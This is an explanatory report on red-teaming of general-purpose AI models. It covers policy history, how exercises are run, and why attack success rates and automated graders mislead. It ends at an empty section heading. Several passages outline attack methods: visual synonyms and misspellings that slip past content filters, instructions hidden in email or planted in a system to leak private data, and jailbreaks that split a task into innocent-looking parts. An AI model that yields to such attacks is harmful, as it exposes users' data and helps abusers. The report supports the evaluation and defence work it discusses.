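# Why red-teaming of general-purpose AI models lacks standards and an industry to perform it at scale

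## What red-teaming is and how policy came to depend on it

Red-teaming is a structured effort to find a system's flaws by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. For AI models, it mostly means writing inputs that might make a model misbehave and recording the outputs. The testers may be the developer's staff, outside experts, members of the public or other AI models. By mid-2024, every major developer claimed to do some form of red-teaming, and governments had begun to write it into agreements, orders and laws.

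General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The most familiar are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A single model may draft a contract, debug software and answer a question about a rash. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and most of the policy described below concerns them.

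### Why testers attack models instead of reading them

An inspector can, at least in principle, learn what an ordinary program will do by reading its instructions, but this doesn't work for a language model. Its developers write a fairly short program that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training then shapes how it answers people. The model's behavior depends on these weights, which contain no readable rules, such as one against giving instructions for a bomb. Researchers can recover some structure from the weights, but nobody can yet use them to list how the model will respond to everything a user might type.

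The range of possible inputs makes a model's failures harder to predict. Andrew Eichen pointed out in a 2024 article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a model's outputs depend heavily on context and shift with small changes in the prompt, so conventional risk assessment can't anticipate all the ways it might fail. Developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output, but people find weak points in these safeguards by trying to get around them. An input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent is called a jailbreak.

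*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures in OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. They used "visual synonyms", asking for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system. The basic case for red-teaming is that deliberately trying to get round a system's defences can reveal flaws like this one.

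### From war games to chatbots

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to American war games in which a "blue team" faced an enemy "red team". Computer security specialists borrowed the term for exercises in which people with hacking skills imitate an attacker by trying to break into a particular network or building. CSET considers this practice relatively mature. It helps that the target is specific and that the team usually knows whether it got in.

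Red-teaming lost its clear target when the term was extended to language models, because it is unclear what counts as breaking a chatbot. An insult, a false statement about an election and a usable recipe for nerve gas are all unwanted outputs, but they require different testers and different thresholds. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report on the practice's spread, says the term has "taken on a life of its own" across industry, regulation and public events.

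OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, began its own research in the middle of that year and found a large literature on attacking software but few standards for attacking language models. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes how the company hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and let them choose their own lines of attack. In 2023, thousands of people, many with no technical background, attacked models from Anthropic and other developers at a public challenge linked to the AI Village of DEF CON, a hacker convention. When governments took up red-teaming that summer, the oldest of these programmes was little more than a year old.

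### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and audits

Policy documents often mention red-teaming alongside other kinds of testing, and people use the names loosely. The differences matter because testers use the methods to answer different questions.

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simple hypothetical example of a red-team exercise. A social media platform is adding a chatbot that generates images and video and that children are likely to use. The platform studies past incidents, asks civil society groups how children come across pornography online, and writes prompts to test whether the chatbot will produce pornography. If deliberate misspellings get past the content filter, the testers can investigate further at once, and the platform can then block such prompts.

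A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. Ofcom gives the example of AI Safety, a trial benchmark that the industry and research group MLCommons released in April 2024. It has more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, and another AI model judges the answers. Because every model gets the same prompts, the scores are comparable, but testers won't try the misspelling trick unless it is already in the set. Red-teaming gives up comparability so that testers can pursue whatever attacks they think of. Much of the argument about standardising it is over how much of that freedom testers should give up to make results more comparable.

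A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. For example, before OpenAI released its o1 models, scientists assessed how well they could develop protocols for biological experiments. OpenAI lists this work under external red-teaming, and CSET finds the line between capability evaluation and red-teaming particularly unclear, with many people using the terms interchangeably. The distinction matters because risk depends on both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. A jailbroken model may do little harm if it knows no useful biology, and a model that refused every tester might still give expert help to someone who finds a new jailbreak. As a partial remedy, CSET suggests that testers who want to assess safeguards run the same attacks on a version of the model without them and compare the results.

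An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the American energy company, failed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the auditor was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron. An AI audit need not involve attacking a model. The auditor might only check whether a developer carried out the red-teaming it had promised. But if nobody has written down what adequate red-teaming consists of, auditors lack criteria and can confirm little more than that an exercise took place.

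### How red-teaming entered policy

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first item in the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was internal and external red-teaming. The companies undertook to look at whether their models could:

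- make it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help find and exploit software vulnerabilities
- use tools and control physical systems
- copy themselves
- cause societal harms such as discrimination

They also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing, which uses inputs designed to cause failure, and to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses. The promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market.

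The drafters acknowledged that the method was unsettled. The paragraph that commits the companies to red-teaming calls it "an open area of scientific inquiry", and another has them adopt "future standards related to red-teaming". The Associated Press noted, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

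Three months later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which had legal force. It defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and together with the developer. These included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods would "most often" do the work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* pointed out that security specialists usually use the term more narrowly, and that under the order a test could count as red-teaming without a security purpose or an attack.

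The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to establish red-teaming guidelines within 270 days, and the Commerce Department to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report their red-team results to the government. These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, even if they had safeguards meant to block such uses. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report how their models performed in tests based on NIST's guidelines. Until those guidelines existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological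 weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

NIST's request for public comment that December shows how much it had to settle, almost down to the definition of red-teaming. NIST (2023) invited views on current best practices, the sequence of steps in an exercise and how to document them, the right mix of backgrounds and skills in a team, and whether small organisations could afford such exercises. It also sought advice on the appropriate "unit of analysis", meaning whether testers should attack a bare model, the system built around it or a particular deployment.

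Some specialists had already advised against relying so heavily on red-teaming. In September 2023, two policy research organisations, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, held a workshop to inform the British government. The workshop summary, *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023), came out the day after Biden signed the order. It described red-teaming as one tool for identifying risk and "not a governance mechanism in itself", and said that any government mandates should concern risk management as a whole rather than single out one method.

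The American requirement ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). His June 2026 order on the review of new models relies on the companies' voluntary cooperation (Alabama Public Radio, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

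Europe's requirement is still in force. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities and reach could do serious damage across the EU's market or society. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. Until there is a harmonised standard (a European standard adopted at the European Commission's request), they may show compliance by following a code of practice. A provider that follows neither must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 55 unchanged.

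The duty does not always require an outside tester. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that accompany the Act, testing may be internal or independent and external, "as appropriate". The EU AI Act also uses the term "red-teaming" differently from the American order. Its *Annex XI*, which lists the documents providers must keep, gives red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing, whereas the American order treated red-teaming as the broad category and adversarial methods as its usual form. A company's structured but non-adversarial search for flaws could therefore have counted as red-teaming under the American order but not as adversarial testing under the Act.

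Eichen offers the best explanation of why officials accepted so much vagueness. It is hard to set a numerical safety limit for a system that writes free text, and much easier to list the outcomes one fears and require independent testers to look for them, as regulators already do in health care and with autonomous vehicles. But this approach leaves the testers, or whoever hires them, to decide how hard to look and what counts as a failure.

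### The claim in three parts

Critics tend to run several complaints together. They are easier to check as separate propositions:

1. There is no agreed method for red-teaming a general-purpose AI model.
2. There are no standards for doing it.
3. No industry can do it at scale.

Hicks and colleagues found in 2023 that the AI community used the term "red-teaming" loosely and lacked shared norms on whom to involve, how to run an exercise and how to share findings. In July 2024, Ofcom saw no clear consensus on how to conduct red-teaming, what skills it takes or what it should lead to. Participants from academia, government and industry at a CSET workshop that December acknowledged that there were "currently no best practices". Still, Ofcom described four steps that exercises typically share, which are to assemble a team and set objectives, attack the model, analyse the outputs and act on them.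 Eichen also thought some consensus on process was emerging. Disagreement seems to be more about what each step involves than about the overall outline.

Anthropic, which does red-teaming itself, complained in June 2024 that developers might use different techniques to test the same threat model (a statement of who might cause harm, by what means and to what end). Even developers who chose the same technique might apply it quite differently, it wrote, so nobody could objectively compare the safety of two systems. Ofcom added that without industry standards, evaluators struggle to know what "good" looks like. Rehse, Valet and Walter, economists at the German research institute ZEW, objected in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (2024) that the AI Act did not clearly explain how to carry out the testing it requires.

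The third proposition, that no industry exists to red-team at scale, has the weakest support in these early sources, which mostly imply it. Anthropic urged policymakers to encourage "a market for professional AI red teaming services" and to certify the organisations in it. In a ZEW announcement, Rehse suggested that the institute's proposal could lead to a specialised market for independent testing. Tech Policy Press described growing demand for independent assessments, with "no suitable funding mechanism" and unpredictable philanthropy filling the gap. None of these sources gives a number of firms, staff or tests. The proposition is false if taken literally, because in November 2024 Ahmad and colleagues already listed organisations specialising in red-teaming services among the outsiders a developer might bring in. The more serious question is whether there are enough competent testers,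 with enough time, computing power and access, to examine the important models before release and again after each major change.

The first proposition is false if separate teams, given the same model and the same threat model, run broadly similar exercises. The second is false if a published document is precise enough that a tester could fail to meet it. Testing the third requires figures on suppliers and the work they complete. Statements from 2023 to 2025 can't settle whether the propositions hold in late 2026. Even the CSET workshop, the latest meeting cited here, took place eight months before Article 55 began to apply.

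## How a red-team exercise is run and where practice diverges

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found little agreement on method in public accounts of red-teaming. They studied six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two of Anthropic's on early versions of Claude, and the public challenge at DEF CON. They also classified 104 research papers and read the comments that companies, academics and civil society groups had sent to NIST. The exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what developers did with the results.

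Some of that variation is harmless, since the exercises covered different models and had different aims. The researchers also saw only what organisations chose to publish. OpenAI and Microsoft have since described their methods in more detail, and their accounts show where practice has settled and where it hasn't.

### Choosing the threat

An exercise starts with a threat model. CSET, in a survey of red-teaming software, treats the threat model as the core design choice because it determines which tests are relevant and which outputs count as harmful. In one of its examples, an AI office assistant that can read and send company email follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a message and leaks private data. In another, a chatbot gives false legal advice to an ordinary user, who relies on it in court. CSET presents both as threat models for red-teaming, although the second involves no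 attacker.

In the six exercises, broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones such as risks to national security. Developers hoped that a loose brief would produce varied attacks, but Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

Ahmad and colleagues, who describe OpenAI's practice, prefer to begin each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results. Outside experts then narrow or widen those priorities, which included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power for GPT-4, and misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3.

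*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. The team breaks each operation down into the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness those methods exploit and the impact. It starts planning from an impact, such as stolen data, and works out how somebody could cause it. The actor may be an ordinary user rather than an attacker. In one operation, testers played users in distress, including some who talked of harming themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

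Both companies therefore start from an explicit account of who might cause harm and how. Practitioners still disagree about whether red-teaming should cover accidents. Participants at CSET's December 2024 workshop generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but CSET notes that some red-teamers and researchers disagree.

### Choosing what to attack

Testers may get the bare model, a model with some safeguards, or the product that customers use. Ahmad and colleagues describe the tradeoffs. An early version without safeguards shows the underlying risks, but the developer may have changed it so much by release that the findings no longer apply. Only the released product shows exactly what users get, but by then users are already exposed to any problems the testers find.

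Whether testers examine only the model or the whole application can determine what they find. Microsoft's testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated component. An attacker could have reached internal resources by uploading a specially made file. No prompt to the underlying model would have revealed this flaw.

A test of the bare model can also show a danger that the product largely removes. Quartz reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an architecture and differ mainly in the controls on their output. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a developer's account of a model's testing, ranks Mythos 5 as the most capable model the company had evaluated on cybersecurity tasks. Fable 5 uses programs called classifiers to detect cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as the older model on such tasks.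 A team that switched off the classifiers would report a very different cyber risk from a team that tested the product.

Even a single document may cover tests of several targets. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the jailbreak tests were run on the model without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production. Gray Swan, which develops automated red-teaming tools, tested a version with safeguards enabled to see whether instructions hidden in outside content could hijack it. OpenAI labels each target, so a careful reader can tell which results apply to which version.

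### Team, budget and instructions

The six exercises used selected experts, crowds or other language models as attackers. Crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Feffer and colleagues concluded that each arrangement skews the findings. Crowd workers with little time look for harms that are easy to elicit, and experts look for the risks they were trained to recognize.

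The time spent on red-teaming still varies widely. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reported that the effort took about six hours. Before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the American government, the same British institute and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz. A failure to find a jailbreak is more persuasive after more hours of testing, but readers can't tell from the total how skilled the testers were or how much time they spent on any one danger.

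Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and automated methods and found 13 ways in which the instructions to testers varied. Some testers got little more than a request to make the AI behave badly, while others got a list of harms with criteria for each.

The researchers then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks, and the researchers tried every attack on five models. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

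More detailed instructions did not reliably produce more successful attacks. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, and 5.3% of the time when they specified steps for making the poison ricin. The higher success rate doesn't make vague instructions better, because they leave the attacker free to pursue an easier harm, and a team worried about ricin learns little from that. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%), but this evidence is weaker because the examples came with particular source texts, and other differences between the five texts could explain the gap.

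### Attacking, judging and stopping

Many published attacks require full access to a model's weights. Microsoft's testers found that simpler methods often work just as well. In one operation, they used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend simple attacks on whole systems because real adversaries are more likely to try them.

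Research papers differ in what they assume an attacker can do. Some in the 2024 survey assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can tamper with the training data. OpenAI and Microsoft both combine human testers with automated ones. For Astra, OpenAI ran a fixed set of attacks written by other AI models, half of them by an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. It also ran attackers that could read Astra's answers and adapt over a conversation.

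Somebody must then decide which outputs count as failures. This is hard partly because people define many harms differently. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with such harms, including hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the researchers thought nobody would defend, such as leaking private information. Microsoft uses AI graders for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains explicit sexual content, and specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Off-the-shelf tools don't make this division easy. CSET examined 18 that can run tests directly on a model. Over half of them use AI graders, and none explicitly provided for human ones.

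OpenAI asks its outside testers to rate the risk of each finding, but the company decides whether an output breaks its policies. Sometimes no policy applies, as when red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI built new safeguards and tests in response.

A team may stop when its time runs out, when it finds a working attack or when new attempts turn up nothing. To train its Phi-3 models, Microsoft repeated rounds of attack and repair across many kinds of harm. Whichever rule a team uses, red-teaming can't prove that a model has no weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

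### The report, the decision and the charge of "security theater"

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. One team released its full set of 38,961 attacks, and no team disclosed its complete costs. Every exercise found problems, but no developer decided against releasing its model. Instead, developers proposed or made changes, often without giving enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the changes worked.

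Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They accept that companies may use red-teaming well in private, and in all six cases it uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Their complaint is that a developer can announce it has done red-teaming and leave regulators unable to tell what that involved.

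One proposed first remedy is a bank of questions for red teams to answer. Before an exercise, a team would state which version of the model it will test, which safeguards are in place and how much risk is acceptable. During the exercise, it would record its members' expertise and incentives, their instructions, and whether their resources match a real adversary's. Afterwards, it would report the costs, who may see the findings, who must fix the problems and how anyone will check the fixes. The bank doesn't specify right answers, so a developer could answer every question candidly and still have run a weak test, but the answers would give outsiders a chance to notice.

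The Astra card answers several of these questions. OpenAI states which safeguards were active, describes its automated attackers and shows how the results change as the attacker gets more attempts. It also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work. OpenAI and Microsoft have in effect arrived at the same cycle, in which testers look for weaknesses, developers fix them, and later automated tests reuse the successful attacks.

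There is no settled standard for what counts as a good enough result. For biology, OpenAI compares Astra's scores with numerical thresholds, such as 31% on a virology test, which is roughly a strong expert's score. The jailbreak section of Astra's system card sets no such threshold. In a separate post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator can't tell from that figure alone whether the remaining 8.5% is tolerable.

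### Two teams, one model, opposite verdicts

A hypothetical case shows the combined effect of these choices. A company asks two competent teams to test whether its model helps with phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money.

| Step | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An amateur who wants a finished scam email | A criminal gang that can edit and combine drafts |
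| Target | The chat product, with its filters | The model without the filters |
| Team | Four security generalists | Two fraud investigators and an attacking AI model |
| Budget | 400 attempts over two days | Three weeks, with no limit on attempts |
| Attack | Direct requests and well-known jailbreaks | Long conversations that split the job into innocent-looking parts |
| What counts as a failure | A ready-to-send email that impersonates a real organisation and asks for a password | Any text that would save the gang substantial work |
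| Stopping rule | Stop after 400 attempts | Stop when one method works in at least 8 of 10 scenarios |
| Result | 6 failures, or 1.5% | One method works in 9 of 10 scenarios |
| Decision | Pass, because the limit is 2% | Fail, because the limit is no repeatable method |

Each team can defend every choice. Team A tested what the public will use and counted only failures that nobody would dispute. Team B focused on the people likely to do the most damage.

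Small changes would reverse either verdict. In its adaptive jailbreak tests on Astra, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in the attacker's budget. Under that rule, the same six failures in 400 would mean the model fails Team A's test. Team B's result depends just as much on its grader. Suppose its best method yields a polite reminder that the reader's password expires on Friday. Either a gang or an IT department could use that message, and because it impersonates no real organisation, it wouldn't count under Team A's definition.

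The company might try to prevent the conflict by giving both teams the same threat model, such as an amateur attacker. That would make their attacks more similar, but the teams could still disagree about the filters, the budget and the acceptable failure rate.

### How much of the method to fix

Proposals for improving red-teaming diverge. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, want it to adopt cybersecurity's discipline and a much wider scope. They object that many companies test only what they have already built. They want a red team to follow the whole system from the first idea to its retirement, starting by asking whether the problem needs AI. Attacks on the model would be one part of the work. They would also borrow cybersecurity's shared catalogues of attack methods and its standard forms for reporting flaws.

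CSET gives a good reason for testing more than the model. How much a language model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's skill, how they use the model and the network they attack. Testing the model alone may help assess the first two factors, but not the third. OpenAI and Mozilla likewise told NIST that they favoured evaluating both models and systems.

The wider scope also creates problems. Majumdar and colleagues concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. The developer of a general-purpose model can't test every product its customers will build, so those customers would have to do some of the testing. And a review that runs from first idea to retirement overlaps with most of risk management, which makes it harder to specify what a red-teamer must do.

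Other critics care more about who decides what counts as harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes current practice as covering "narrow slices of AI risk", those that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or have caused public controversy. Researchers drawing on observations of the 2023 DEF CON challenge went further, arguing that red-teaming "cannot effectively assess and mitigate the harms" of AI in social settings (quoted in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026).

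Microsoft has accepted part of this criticism. Its red team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for tests involving distressed users. It also tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well, but it has not established whether the same is true of languages with less training data. The case for involving affected groups is strongest when a team chooses threats and judges outputs, because testers can't look for a harm they don't recognise. It is weaker for dangers such as nerve agents, because few members of the public could tell a working recipe from a useless one.

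A third group fears that a fixed procedure would destroy what makes red-teaming useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which measures harms that people already know about. Their team connected a language model to speech software and showed that it could hold a spoken conversation designed to defraud the listener. They had to invent that test because existing benchmarks didn't cover the risk. GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices is a similar case. Bullwinkel and colleagues want organisations to communicate their methods more clearly, but they warn that individual frameworks are "often overly restrictive" and ask others to use only the parts of their own framework that fit.

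By contrast, *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that testers who want to compare results must define in advance the quantity they are estimating and the threat model behind it. The same paper quotes Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to automated, quantitative tests later. This suggests a division of labour in which testers explore freely first and the strict rules apply to the tests built from their findings.

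A standard could also specify what testers record and leave them free to choose their attacks. Feffer and colleagues argue for this in their 2026 study, at least for instructions. Where publishing the exact wording would help attackers, they suggest describing it along their 13 dimensions. This would take little effort and would let an outsider see why the two phishing teams disagreed. But someone would still have to decide how much help to fraudsters is acceptable. For this reason, Ahmad and colleagues, who wrote their paper at a developer, say that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds".

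## What red-team results can and cannot measure

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a grader judges to have produced the unwanted behaviour. For example, 6 successes in 400 attempts give a rate of 1.5%. Developers cite these rates to argue that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers use them to rank attacks. Many of these comparisons are unsound because the rates were measured with different prompts, attempt limits, graders or definitions of harm.

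### One try or 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, likens red-teaming to medical trials. If more patients are alive two years after taking a new drug than three years after taking an old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. An attack success rate also estimates an underlying probability, and testers can compare two rates only if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability accurately. To define that probability, testers have to state which harmful requests they are sampling, what the attacker can do, what counts as success and how they combine several tries into one result.

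The last of these choices can affect the result more than the others. One published study compared two jailbreak methods on a version of Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request, had a model pick the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that answer was harmful. For the other method, they generated only one answer per request.

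The effect of extra tries is easy to calculate. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 392 tries it is 98%. A tester could therefore report 1%, 63% or 98% for the same model and attack, depending on the number of tries.

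Chouldechova and colleagues checked how much of a jailbreak's apparent success might come from repetition. They took 160 requests from another study and gave each one to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best specialised jailbreak in the other study had scored 88%, although the two studies' graders were not identical.

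The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose half the requests never work and the other half work 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries will succeed on only about 43% of the requests. Nobody can reliably convert a one-try rate into a many-try rate without knowing how the chances vary across requests. In the Llama experiments, settings that made the outputs more random mostly left the average one-try rate near 20% but raised the many-try rate, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

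The choice of requests can also make success rates misleading. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. For the ten requests in a category on political activities, the original study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one of the ten cases, might break it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two, which makes those rates much less alarming.

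### What graders get wrong

Graders make two kinds of mistake. They miss real failures, and they flag safe outputs. If *a* is the true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures the grader catches and *f* the share of safe outputs it wrongly flags, then on average

reported rate = *s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and a grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the grader catches 90 of the 100 failures and also flags 198 of the 9,900 safe outputs. The tester reports 288 failures, or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of them are false alarms. If the developer then halves the true failure rate, the reported rate falls only to 2.4%.

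A tester who knows both of the grader's error rates can calculate the true failure rate from the observed one, but when failures are rare, a small change in the rate of false flags greatly changes the result. If the grader in this example wrongly flagged 2.5% of safe outputs instead of 2%, the same 2.9% would imply a true failure rate of about 0.4%.

Graders can also make different errors on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a hypothetical case in which two models each fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on both. One model appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the grader makes a different mix of mistakes on each. In a similar real case, researchers testing Claude 2.1 found that their graders often marked one type of safe response from the model as harmful, which they rarely did with other models.

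Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much real graders disagree. They attacked two older Llama models with GCG, a method that adds a computer-generated string of characters to a request, and gave the same 1,040 answers to eight automated graders. One researcher labelled every answer by hand and found 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. The table compares four of the graders with those labels.

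| Grader | Successes missed (of 48) | Other answers flagged (of 992) | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, performs almost as well as the imaginary grader above, catching 94% of the successes and wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. But a plausible overall success rate is weak evidence that a grader works. OpenAI's moderation tool produced a rate of 5.6%, closer to the human figure than Llama Guard's 6.3%, yet it caught only 13 of the 48 successes.

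The choice of grader could reverse the ranking of the two models. On the same 520 answers from Llama 3, the HarmBench classifier gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and OpenAI's tool gave 7.7%. Llama 3 appeared safer than Llama 2 when graded by HarmBench but less safe when graded by OpenAI's tool, although only the difference under OpenAI's tool was statistically significant after correction. The human labels showed little difference between the models. HarmBench mostly missed fake news and fake reviews, while OpenAI's tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

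Some disagreement between graders is error, and some reflects different views of what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 produced an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. A grader may be checking whether the model followed the instruction or whether the result could hurt anyone, and the two criteria can lead to different verdicts. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

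The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point more than the truth. The study also gives some grounds for trusting automated graders. GPT-4o with explicit criteria matched the human labels most closely, which suggests that writing the criteria down helps. And all eight graders scored a second attack, which alters a model's internals to disable its tendency to refuse, 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG. Automated grading can establish a difference that large, but it can't reliably separate 4% from 5%.

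### Scale's cyber-misuse test

A recent commercial comparison avoids several of these problems. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how their company, Scale, tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts in September 2026. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as breaking into systems and stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model graded the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

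The worst performer, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model did so on fewer than 16%, and the best two on fewer than 1%.

The gap between 44% and 1% is probably real, because all six models were tested on the same prompts and graded by the same definition of a violation. It is far larger than sampling error, and a grader would have to be very inconsistent to create it. The order of the best two models is much less certain, because a rate under 1% means at most 18 violations, and a few grading mistakes could reverse it.

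The test used only single-message prompts, though, so it measures just part of a model's resistance to hackers. Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless, and they advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs. A model that scores under 1% on single messages may do much worse against split-up jobs or as a coding agent. The score also can't show whether a model is useful to defenders, since a model that refused everything would score zero. Scale counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure and writes each topic in four versions to check that a model's caution rises with the risk.

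Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and that its method can detect the differences. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though the large gap is consistent with what other testers have found about open-weight models.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

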